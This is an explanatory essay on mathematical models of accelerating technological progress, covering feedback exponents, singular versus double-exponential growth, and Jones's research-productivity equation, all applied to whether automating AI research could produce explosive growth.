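# When technological progress compounds into runaway acceleration

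## What it means for progress to compound

Technological progress compounds when earlier advances help to produce later ones. In computing, the usual example, engineers design new chips with software that runs on existing chips, so a better computer makes the next one easier to design. Medicine also improves year after year, but its progress mostly doesn't compound. A better heart drug keeps patients alive but does little to help chemists find the next one.

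Economists, physicists and AI researchers have all modelled this kind of feedback. In some models, it makes progress accelerate without limit. In others, it produces only steady growth, a temporary spurt or a slowdown. The result can depend on seemingly minor quantities, such as how much harder each discovery is than the one before.

Progress is cumulative when people keep old gains and add new ones to them. This is true of nearly all technology. In medicine, for example, doctors can still prescribe an old heart drug after a new one arrives. A feedback loop also requires that the improved technology be an input to further improvement, as computers are in chip design.

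Measuring the speed of progress requires a number for how good a technology is, such as the amount of computation a dollar buys. This number is the technology level, A, and its growth rate is its proportional increase per year, (dA/dt)/A. If a chip maker adds 10 units of computation per dollar in a year, that is 10% growth from a starting level of 100 units but only 1% from 1,000. A constant growth rate g, compounded continuously, can also be expressed as a doubling time of ln 2/g years, or about 0.693/g. A doubles every 34.7 years at 2% growth and every 6.9 years at 10%.

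### Four patterns of growth

*Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014) works through an example that applies to technology as well as prices. A quantity starts at 2 and grows at 2% a year, and its growth rate doubles each time the quantity doubles. Keeping the same start but changing the rule for the growth rate gives three other histories. The figures are in years.

| Pattern, and what happens to the growth rate at each doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | First ten together |
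|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing: it halves | 34.7 | 69.3 | 138.6 | 277.3 | 35,454 |
| Exponential: it stays at 2% | 34.7 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 346.6 |
| Super-exponential but not singular: it rises by 2 percentage points | 34.7 | 17.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 | 101.5 |
| Singular: it doubles | 34.7 | 17.3 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 69.2 |

In this example, A never stops growing, but its growth rate falls because it gains roughly the same amount every year, which is a smaller and smaller fraction of what is already there. Exponential growth means a constant growth rate, so every doubling takes equally long. Growth of 2% a year forever is therefore exponential, although in everyday speech the word often just means "very fast".

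Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential, however steep. If A grows at 2% a year during its first doubling, 4% during its second, 6% during its third and so on, its growth rate eventually exceeds any fixed rate, but A never becomes infinite. The successive doublings take 34.7 years multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of those fractions has no upper limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Only a finite number of doublings therefore fit before any given date. The first hundred take about 180 years and the first thousand about 259.

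Singular growth is super-exponential growth that, in the model, reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, if the first doubling takes 34.7 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doubling times add up to 69.3 years, so infinitely many doublings are complete by then.

Growth rates can keep rising without producing a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If this pattern continued, the capability level A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date, although someone used to the standard economic models might mistake it for the approach to a singularity. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call it a "Type I" growth explosion when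 growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at any moment, and a "Type II" explosion when output becomes infinite in finite time.

Early data may not help much in distinguishing singular growth from growth that is merely super-exponential. In the worked example, the two follow identical paths for 52 years and two doublings. Sornette and Cauwels even plot a singular curve that has a gentler slope than an exponential for most of its course and pulls ahead only near the end.

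The same progress can also be linear on one measure and exponential on another. Chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two strengths gives the odds that one player beats the other. Ord points out that the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Taking logarithms can likewise turn super-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth. Singular growth remains singular, because if A passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm.

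### How to read a model's infinity

Computation per dollar will never become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it will. The model must fail by the date on which it predicts infinity. Sornette and Cauwels find this useful because it means that some change of regime has to come, in practice slightly before the calculated date.

Their physical illustration is a dripping tap. A drop hangs from the tap by a neck of water. As the neck thins, the stress on the water in it rises, which makes the water flow out faster and thins the neck further. This feedback is strong enough to produce a singularity in finite time, which in a real tap means that the neck breaks and the drop falls.

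The date when a model reaches infinity is not a forecast, but it does not discredit the model for earlier dates. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) accepts that nothing infinite exists on a finite Earth but argues that such equations can still describe a process accurately until close to that date. In the worked example, the quantity has grown 64-fold with just over a year left before that date, and 256-fold with a little over three months left. A model that broke down a year early would have been right for more than 98% of the period and through six doublings.

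Real data sometimes behave this way. Sornette and Cauwels fitted two curves to the price of Bitcoin before it fell at the end of November 2013. The exponential curve implied average growth of almost 700% a year, but it was much too steep for most of the run and too flat at the end. A hyperbola, the simplest singular curve, in which the value is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity, captured the acceleration. One price run is weak evidence about technology, where no crowd of buyers bids up the level, but it does show that a singular curve can fit well for a while and then stop applying.

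The equation does not determine what happens after the breakdown. Asset prices tend to crash, while animal populations more often level off. Sheep, for example, multiplied almost exponentially after settlers brought them to Tasmania around 1800, then their numbers flattened into an S-shaped curve as food became limited. Ord expects that a singular curve could likewise turn out to be the lower part of an S. If the curve rose by many orders of magnitude before levelling off, the singular model would have described most of the rise despite holding only for a short time.

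Sometimes a model's own assumptions show where it breaks down. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the best-known singular curve, the physicist Heinz von Foerster's law of human population with its "Doomsday" in 2026, from the premise that each person becomes slightly more productive as numbers rise. The derivation works only while that effect is small. Near the singular date, the modelled population is so large that this approximation no longer holds.

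A few infinities are harmless because they come only from the way of measuring. Suppose engineers rate a machine by its mean time between failures. If the machine becomes perfectly reliable one day, that measure goes to infinity, while the share of tasks done correctly only reaches 100%. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for a singularity that disappears under a different measure.

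### Speeding up once and accelerating

People often say that progress is accelerating when they mean that it has become faster. Suppose computation per dollar doubles every two years, and a new method makes the whole process run ten times as fast. It would then double every 73 days, and each calendar year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. But the number of doublings per year would stay constant at five. In Ord's notation, the technology has gone from A(t) to A(10t), which is a steeper curve of the same shape.

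*Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth models, lists a permanent rise in the growth rate as one possible effect of AI, separate from continuous acceleration. It cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, which raised world growth from near zero to more than 2% a year.

Such a jump in the growth rate takes time. While the rate is climbing, growth is super-exponential, and each doubling is shorter than the last. Ord thinks it plausible that this would happen if machines gradually took over AI research, with the growth rate rising from a human pace towards a machine pace and then levelling off. Until it levelled off, someone measuring the growth rate could not tell this temporary acceleration from an unlimited one.

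### Two kinds of condition

A technology runs away only if each gain makes the next gain of the same proportion come sooner. Exponential growth involves some feedback, since a more advanced technology improves by more units per year, but every doubling still takes as long as the last. Acceleration requires feedback strong enough to make each doubling take less time than the one before.

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate rises as A rises while all outside inputs stay fixed. A chip industry that hires more engineers every year doesn't meet this condition if its computers contribute nothing to design, even though its growth rate may rise. Which inputs count as outside depends on what the feedback loop includes. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes money, because better technology raises output and higher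 output pays for more research. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if this economic loop and the technological one, in which research fields improve each other, are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machines improve machines, and this feedback drives change too fast to foresee. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the basic argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Despite its name, the singularity does not require output to become infinite in finite time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil dates it to about 2045, and Aghion and colleagues interpret him as expecting only a Type I explosion.

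A threshold condition is simpler. It holds when progress outpaces some opposing process, whether or not progress is accelerating. For example, a leaking boat stays afloat if its crew bail water out faster than it comes in, even if removing one bucketful doesn't make the next easier to remove.

Longevity escape velocity is a threshold of this sort. It is the rate of medical progress at which a person's remaining life expectancy stops falling as they age. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey compares ageing to jumping off a cliff with a jet pack, where gravity pulls constantly and weak thrust only delays the landing.

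Suppose, for simplicity, that a person loses one year of remaining life with each year of ageing. Medicine that restores four months each year slows the decline, and medicine that restores thirteen months reverses it. Researchers can sustain that reversal by keeping up the same pace without accelerating, so steady progress is enough here, though it would never satisfy a feedback condition.

Conversely, feedback strong enough to send a quantity to infinity can still act too slowly for a given purpose. Suppose someone needs a technology to be growing at 10% a year within fifty years. The singular quantity in the worked example grows at 2% a year for its first 34.7 years and at 4% until year 52, and it does not pass 10% until after year 60.

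The two conditions also call for different evidence. Checking a threshold means comparing two rates that people can measure today and judging whether the faster one will last. A feedback condition depends on how the growth rate will respond as A rises to levels nobody has observed. Ord shows that for singular growth, no finite set of data can settle this without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because returns can strengthen or weaken as A rises further.

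## When each gain must speed up the next

Whether each doubling of a technology takes less time than the one before depends on how the pace of progress changes as its level A rises. The simplest useful assumption is that the pace goes up as some power of the level:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here k is a constant and p is the feedback exponent. Doubling A doubles the number of units A gains per year if p = 1, quadruples it if p = 2, and leaves it unchanged if p = 0. According to Ord, economists typically use this form. In their models of research, p depends on how much extra effort speeds up discovery and how fast discoveries get harder to make.

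### The power law

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. This factor is exact because, although the growth rate also changes during a doubling, it changes by the same proportions each time. Successive doublings get longer if p is below 1 and shorter if p is above 1.

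To find A at a given date, put the terms in A on one side, dA/A^p = k dt, and integrate. If A starts at A₀ and its initial growth rate is g, the solution is

A(t) = A₀[1 + (1 − p)gt]^(1/(1−p))

for every p except 1, where it is the familiar exponential A₀e^(gt).

Suppose computation per dollar starts at 1 unit and at first grows at 10% a year. Three values of p give very different histories.

| Feedback exponent | 1st doubling (years) | 2nd | 3rd | Level after 10 years | Level after 19 years |
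|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 | 2.25 | 3.8 |
| p = 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| p = 1.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 4 | 400 |

With p = 0.5, progress never stops, but the growth rate falls to 5% by year 20 and to 1.7% after a century. With p = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes 20 years in total. The formula for this case, A = 1/(1 − 0.05t)², gives the same date because its denominator reaches zero at year 20.

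For any p above 1, the end date is 1/((p − 1)g) years from the start. At an initial 10% a year, that is 10 years for p = 2, 100 years for p = 1.1 and 1,000 years for p = 1.01. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) wrote the exponent as (n+1)/n, which puts the singularity at time n in his units. As the exponent approaches 1, the singularity comes later. Any exponent above 1 still guarantees an end date in the model, though the date may be too remote to matter. After fifty years, A reaches 169 with p = 1.01 and 148 with p = 1, and the growth rate in the first case has risen only from 10% to 10.5%.

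The growth rate rises smoothly here, whereas in the previous section's example it jumped after each doubling. The quantity therefore becomes infinite sooner. If it starts at 2% growth with p = 2, this takes 50 years instead of 69.3.

When p is below 1, A eventually grows as t^(1/(1−p)), which is linear at p = 0 and the square of time at p = 0.5. Even at p = 0.999, A grows roughly as the thousandth power of time and eventually falls behind every growing exponential. Growth is exponential only when p is exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge.

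Some growth theorists have nevertheless defended p = 1 by elimination. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reports their argument that knowledge should neither become infinite at a finite date in the future, as it does when p is above 1, nor have started from zero at a finite date in the past, as it does when p is below 1. (In the example with p = 0.5, the formula puts A at zero 20 years before the start.) Sandberg objects that a highly abstract model of a complicated process need not hold for all time, so its behaviour in the distant past or future is no reason to reject it. That seems right, so the exponent still has to be measured.

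### The blow-up condition

A power of A is only one form that feedback could take. Ord therefore considers dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that sets the pace of progress from the current level. At level A, the technology gains f(A) units a year, so a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the end date:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

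If this integral is finite, A passes every level before t* and growth is singular. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Singular growth also requires f to stay above zero at every level on the way, because progress would otherwise stall where f reached zero. For a power law, the integral is finite exactly when p is above 1.

Adding up doubling times, as in the earlier table of growth patterns, is an equivalent test. A power law with p above 1 gives the singular pattern, in which each doubling multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor. If each doubling only adds a fixed number of percentage points to the growth rate, growth is super-exponential but has no end date.

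The rule f(A) = kA log A, where log is the natural logarithm, produces this second pattern. Its growth rate is k log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. A still stays finite at every date, because log A increases at a rate equal to the growth rate of A, k log A. Since that rate is proportional to log A itself, log A grows as an ordinary exponential, which is finite at every date. A is therefore the exponential of an exponential, a pattern called double-exponential growth.

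Double exponential growth can outpace singular growth for a long time. Moravec's version of the rule adds 1 to the logarithm so that growth can start from A = 1. With an initial growth rate of 10% a year, it becomes dA/dt = 0.1A(1 + log A), and the first three doublings take 5.3, 3.4 and 2.6 years. Each is shorter than the same doubling under the power law with p = 1.5. The double exponential stays ahead until about year 18.7, by which time both quantities have grown more than 240-fold. At year 20, when the power law reaches infinity, the double exponential has reached about 595. It reaches about 194 million at year 30.

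Moravec found that a small change to the rule, squaring the factor (1 + log A), restores the end date. In this example, growth then becomes infinite at year 10. Multiplying by the logarithm of the logarithm instead of squaring gives a triple exponential with no end date. Raising that new factor to any power above 1 brings the singularity back. The same happens with every further layer of logarithms, so no simple formula separates singular growth from merely super-exponential growth.

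Singular growth also varies in shape. Under the rule dA/dt = e^A, starting from zero, A becomes infinite at time 1 but is only 2.3 at time 0.9 and 4.6 at time 0.99, so nearly all of the growth happens at the last moment. Under dA/dt = A(log A)², A grows faster than any power law, yet Ord considers this growth less explosive because less of it comes at the end.

### Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the idea of a technological singularity in a 1993 essay that contained no equations. Moravec (1999) tried to express the idea mathematically in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, just as the gains from a better circuit design and a better sorting algorithm multiply together. Speed V is then e^W, where W is the world's stock of knowledge.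 If a constant number of people add to W at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as in the usual form of Moore's law.

Moravec next assumed that computers do the research, so knowledge grows in proportion to their speed: dW/dt = V. This means dV/dt = V², a power law with p = 2, and speed becomes infinite at a finite date. He thought it more realistic to add a steady human contribution. Progress then looks like an ordinary Moore's law for a long time before the computers' contribution takes over, but speed still becomes infinite at a finite date.

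Moravec considered V = e^W too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker links between knowledge and speed and was surprised by how weak the link could be before the singularity disappeared. The singularity remained with V = W², which would hold if the number of computers and the power of each both rose in proportion to knowledge, but not with V = W. He could not solve the cases in between in 1999, but did so in 2003 with equations that contain layers of logarithms.

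By then he was discussing exponents with Vinge and Kurzweil. Kurzweil saw no good theoretical reason for knowledge to grow as a power of itself greater than 1. He preferred A log A, because he could justify each factor separately. He argued that a network with n users benefits n people, which gives a factor of n. But its value to each user grows only with the logarithm of n, since the internet does not become twice as useful to one person when the number of users doubles. The total value is therefore n log n. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n², which would imply a singularity if knowledge grew in proportion to it.

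Kurzweil's other reason was that a singularity would require "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". This argument is weaker than the one about networks. A double exponential also passes any finite limit, though somewhat later, so a finite world rules it out as a permanent law too.

Kurzweil also thought the data supported him. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he reported that computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year by the time he wrote. Those figures show a rising growth rate, but three rounded numbers can't distinguish a double exponential from a power law. Under a double exponential like his, the doubling time falls by the same factor in equal periods, for example from 3 years to 1.7 to 1.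 Under a power law with p above 1, it falls by the same amount in equal periods until it reaches zero at the end date. If Kurzweil's three dates lie about fifty years apart, his doubling times fall along a straight line that reaches zero in the 2050s, which corresponds to a p of about 1.03.

The same appendix derives double-exponential growth in another way. Knowledge and computing power feed each other, which alone gives exponential growth, and the money and equipment devoted to computing also grow exponentially. Together these make knowledge grow double-exponentially. But the growth in resources comes from outside the loop, so the acceleration is not self-sustaining. If resources stopped growing, the same equations would give a constant growth rate. Sandberg asks why resources shouldn't depend on knowledge, given that better technology makes an economy richer. With any such feedback, the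 equations behave like a power law with an exponent above 1 and again produce the singularity that Kurzweil wanted to avoid.

Ord arrived at A log A independently and gives a similar justification. Suppose A is the number of AI systems doing research, and each contributes in proportion to log A because it learns a little from the others' work. Their combined contribution is then proportional to A log A. He thinks this is plausible but fragile, since duplicated effort or harder discoveries could easily keep growth from being super-exponential. Super-exponential growth without a singularity becomes much more likely once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

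### What measurements can settle

Rising growth rates over the observed stretch of a technology's history don't prove that its growth is singular. They would under a power law, where any increase in the growth rate implies an end date. But in Ord's example, a quantity grows at 10%, then 20%, then 30% a month and never becomes infinite. The corresponding rule is A multiplied by the square root of 0.2 log A, which is weaker even than A log A.

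Under a power law, the growth rate is instead inversely proportional to the time left before the end date, so a rate that rose from 10% to 20% in one month would become infinite a month later. The observed 30% would rule out that curve, but not singular growth under some other rule.

Measuring the exponent directly runs into a similar problem. Researchers can estimate an elasticity, which is how many percent faster A rises when A itself is 1% higher. Under a power law, the elasticity equals p at every level of A. Under the double-exponential rule 0.1A(1 + log A), it is 2 at the start, 1.32 after three doublings and about 1.13 when A reaches 1,000, and it never falls all the way to 1.

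An analyst who trusted the power law would therefore conclude at every stage that a singularity was coming. At the start, a p of 2 and a growth rate of 10% put it ten years away. After three doublings, the excess of p over 1 has shrunk and the growth rate has risen by the same factor, so the formula still gives ten years. Because the formula gives ten years at every stage, the forecast date would move one year later every year.

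A slowdown can also mislead. Suppose A follows the power law with p = 0.5 for 20 years, while its growth rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the exponent then changes to 1.5. A would still become infinite at year 60. The blow-up condition covers every level of A up to infinity, so Ord holds that no finite set of data can show on its own whether A will blow up. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for singular growth, and recommends watching how the elasticity changes as A rises.

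Recent data on AI illustrate the difficulty. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a given system can complete half the time. It found that an exponential curve closely fits the growth of this "time horizon" from 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fits an S-shaped curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. On that curve, growth began to slow in June 2025.

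Part of the disagreement comes from how the curves were fitted. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling the same weight whether the tasks take minutes or hours. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so the most recent and longest values dominate. Their curve has a much smaller average squared error, but they warn that the two fits are not directly comparable. They also describe how a series of S-curves could look exponential. If total capability is the product of several technologies, a new one can take over as an older one levels off, and growth continues as long as new technologies keep arriving. In their account, training models to reason step by step took over from building larger models.

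Ge and colleagues say the data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or a plateau, and they present their curve as a reason to be cautious about forecasts. No plateau had appeared by August 2026, when Ord described the growth in time horizons as exponential or perhaps super-exponential.

Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed form. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates time horizons to estimate when AI systems will be able to do all of a leading developer's coding. One of its 33 parameters determines whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that parameter alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049. The note suggests that the time horizon is probably too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter precisely, and its simpler model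 leaves the horizon out.

### Changing the measure

Every result so far also depends on what A measures. Suppose computation per dollar follows a power law with p = 1.5. If engineers instead track its square, they will find p = 1.25, and if they track its square root, they will find p = 2. In general, replacing A with A^m, for any positive m, divides p − 1 by m. Estimates of p from different measures are therefore hard to compare, though they will all fall on the same side of 1 and, if p is above 1, give the same end date.

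Taking logarithms can reduce super-exponential growth to exponential growth, as with the double exponential above, but it does not remove a singularity. In the example with p = 1.5, the logarithm of A is only 6.0 at year 19 and 10.6 at year 19.9, but it still becomes infinite at year 20.

Ord calls two measures "similar" if each must grow without bound whenever the other does. Any measure and its logarithm are similar, so researchers looking for singular growth can use either one. But some measures are not similar, and then one can become infinite while the other stays modest.

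Time between failures, the earlier example of a harmless infinity, can become infinite through steady improvement alone. Suppose a machine does one task an hour and fails at 10% of them, and engineers lower the failure rate by one percentage point a year. The average time between failures starts at 10 hours. It reaches 20 hours after five years, 100 hours after nine and infinity after ten, when the failures stop. This growth exactly follows a power law with p = 2. Yet accuracy rose from 90% to 100% in equal yearly steps, and the earlier improvements did not help produce the later ones.

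METR's time horizon may behave in a similar way. The AI Futures Project argues that the horizon should eventually go to infinity because AI systems will one day outperform people on tasks of every length. Ord accepts that this could happen, but says an infinite horizon would only mean that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's tests, however long they were. Such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. An upward bend in the horizon is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is speeding itself up.

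Computing efficiency, the measure in many models of AI research, is narrow, though unlike accuracy it has no upper bound. Much recent progress in AI has come from training systems on problems where a program can check the answer. Ord points out that a system with unlimited computation might still do poorly where no such check exists. Efficiency could therefore go to infinity in a model of AI research while the system remained worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

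## How diminishing returns counter the feedback

Better technology can speed up research, but each improvement also leaves fewer easy ones to find. The feedback exponent p is the net result of these two effects. Economists estimate p with an equation that separates the two effects from each other and from the number of researchers.

### Jones's equation

The standard equation comes from the economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Ord writes it as

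dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each one is. The parameter λ measures how strongly additional research effort raises the rate of discovery, and β measures how fast discovery gets harder as A rises.

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5, a laboratory that quadruples its staff only doubles its rate of discovery, because several teams solve the same problem and everyone spends more time on coordination. Economists call this "stepping on toes". It affects people who work at the same time, so ten researchers can achieve more in ten years than a hundred can in one.

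If ideas get harder to find, which economists call "fishing out", β is above 0. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of A, δL^λ A^(−β). If β = 0, a team of constant size raises A by the same percentage every year. If β = 1, the team adds the same amount to A every year, so the percentage growth shrinks. If β is above 1, the amount added each year also shrinks.

Many growth models before 1995 in effect assumed that β was 0, which implied that a country with more researchers would grow faster for as long as it kept them. Jones found that this prediction did not fit industrialised economies, where the number of researchers had risen greatly but growth rates had not.

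### When people do the research

With a fixed number of researchers, L^λ is constant, and the equation becomes a power law with p = 1 − β, so p is below 1 whenever β is above 0. Each doubling of A then takes 2^β times as long as the one before. A keeps growing, but its growth rate falls towards zero. If β were 0.5, a fixed workforce would produce the earlier example with p = 0.5, in which growth slowed from 10% to 5% in 20 years.

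Steady growth needs a growing workforce. For the growth rate δL^λ A^(−β) to stay constant, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β. This happens when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, or

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, the technology grows by 1% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, so eventually does the growth rate's support, and progress slows. Since researchers cannot outnumber the population, Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows. (Technology may in turn have allowed the population to grow, which would make people part of the feedback loop.)

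A single increase in the research workforce raises the level of technology, A, for good but raises its growth rate only temporarily. If a government doubles the number of researchers once, the growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 2^λ. The extra discoveries use up easy ideas sooner, so the growth rate gradually returns to its old path. A ends up 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been.

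Each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles A roughly r times. If λ = 1, every year of one researcher's work adds the same amount to A^β. After a long time, A^β is therefore proportional to all the work done so far, and A is proportional to that total raised to the power 1/β, which equals r in this case.

### When the technology does the research

Now suppose that the technology supplies the researchers. In recent models of AI, A is the efficiency of the software, measured by how many human-equivalent researchers a given computer can run. If C is the amount of computing hardware, the research workforce is

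L = CA

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is again a power law, now with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if p > 1, that is, if λ > β. For positive β, this is equivalent to r > 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* states the threshold in this form.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the exponent as the sum of two feedback loops. In the first, existing knowledge affects how easy the next discovery is, which contributes 1 − β. In the second, better technology adds research labour, which contributes λ. The labour loop has to make up for whatever the knowledge loop loses to diminishing returns.

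When A doubles, the workforce doubles too, because the same computers can now run twice as many researchers. But the next doubling is harder, and completing it in the same time would take 2^(1/r) times the original workforce. Progress speeds up if 2^(1/r) is less than two.

| Returns to research (r) | Workforce needed to keep pace after A doubles | Time for each doubling compared with the last, if λ = 1 |
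|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 8.7 times as large | 4.4 times as long |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 5 | 1.15 times | 0.57 times |

The value of r determines whether the exponent p is above or below 1, but its distance from 1 also depends on λ, since p − 1 = λ(1 − 1/r). With r = 2 and an initial growth rate of 10% a year, the model reaches infinity after 20 years if λ = 1 and after 40 years if λ = 0.5. Duplication of effort can therefore delay the end date considerably even when r stays the same. Because λ is at most 1 and β is above 0, p is always below 2, which limits how explosive this kind of growth can be.

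Cunningham and colleagues point out that I. J. Good left out this condition when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In the equation, progress slows down if r is below 1, even if machines do all of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds that progress accelerates only while r stays above 1.

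The model treats labour as the only input to research, although researchers also need computers to run experiments. Epoch AI warns that the model overstates the case for a singularity if better software does little to reduce the cost of those experiments. However, A measures only efficiency, so the model's workforce grows but its members never become more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and thinks it may be a lower bound, since the machines could also work on improving their intelligence.

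### Measuring how much harder ideas get

The best-known estimates of β come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper starts from the identity that a technology's growth rate equals the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, which is the percentage growth each researcher produces. If research productivity falls as the technology advances, ideas are getting harder to find.

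Counting researchers is difficult because many firms publish only their research spending. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide that spending by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an "effective" number of researchers. This keeps a general rise in salaries from being counted as a rise in research effort.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured research productivity in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy, and found that it was falling sharply while research effort rose substantially. Three of the cases allow a simple estimate of β. If λ = 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), so β is the yearly rate of decline in research productivity divided by the yearly growth rate of A. The figures below are rounded.

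| Case | Growth in A per year | Fall in research productivity per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 35% | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Crop yields | 1.5% | 4% to 6% | 2.7 to 4 | 0.25 to 0.4 |
| US economy | 1.6% | 5% | 3.1 | 0.32 |

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is continuous growth of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues calculate that sustaining this growth now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 21 times over the period, while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times. Each doubling of the number of researchers therefore went with about five doublings of density, which gives an r near 5.

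According to *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have grown by about 1.5% a year since 1960, but only because research effort kept rising.

In medicine, one measure of research productivity was the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved per unit of effort, based on the pharmaceutical industry's research spending. It fell by about 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015. Another measure was the years of life saved by falling death rates from cancer and heart disease. For cancer, research productivity fell by about 1% a year if effort means published papers, but by nearly 6% if it means clinical trials. NBER describes the medical results as more mixed than the others.

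Research productivity in individual firms fell faster, by 8% to 10% a year. For the economy as a whole, a fall of 5% a year means research productivity halves about every fourteen years. An r of 0.32 means doubling the level of productivity takes almost nine times the research effort. Epoch AI re-estimated r at about 0.25, which raises the requirement to sixteen times.

Research productivity has fallen faster each year for chips than for the economy as a whole. But feedback depends on how much it falls per doubling of A, and that fall is much smaller for chips. Research productivity falls by about 13% each time chip density doubles, compared with about 88% each time the economy's productivity doubles. Chip research has become so much harder because chip density has doubled so many times.

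Progress can continue despite diminishing returns. In the chip industry, research productivity fell during decades of steady exponential growth, which continued because firms kept adding researchers. The essay *Draft for comment* argues that people outside academic economics often misread the paper as implying that progress must stop.

### Why chips did not explode

An r of 5 is far above the threshold of 1, but the growth rate of chip density did not run away because the threshold applies only if the technology supplies its own researchers. In the chip industry, people did most of the research, and denser chips did not produce more engineers.

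Better chips helped engineers by improving their design tools, but the estimate of β already includes this help. Bloom and colleagues compared density with research effort, so their figures show how fast discovery got harder for engineers using those improving tools. With research effort fixed, p was about 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues likewise conclude that traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors fall below the threshold when research labour is constant.

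The equation gives a rough idea of how much the additional researchers mattered. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, density would have grown about 800-fold in forty years, instead of about 1.2 million-fold, if chip makers had kept their research effort at its starting level. Its growth rate would have fallen from 35% to about 9% a year.

Chips could have changed this outcome without taking over all of the research. Each doubling of density required only about 15% more research effort to keep up the pace. If each new generation of chips had supplied more than that, on top of the help design tools already gave, growth would have accelerated with no new engineers. In the economy as a whole, the technology would have to supply almost nine times the effort at each doubling.

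If programs running on the chips had done all the design work, and their effective number had doubled with density, p would have been 1.8. Starting from 35% growth, the model then reaches infinity in about three and a half years. Building a chip factory can take longer than that, so the equation leaves out something important about making chips.

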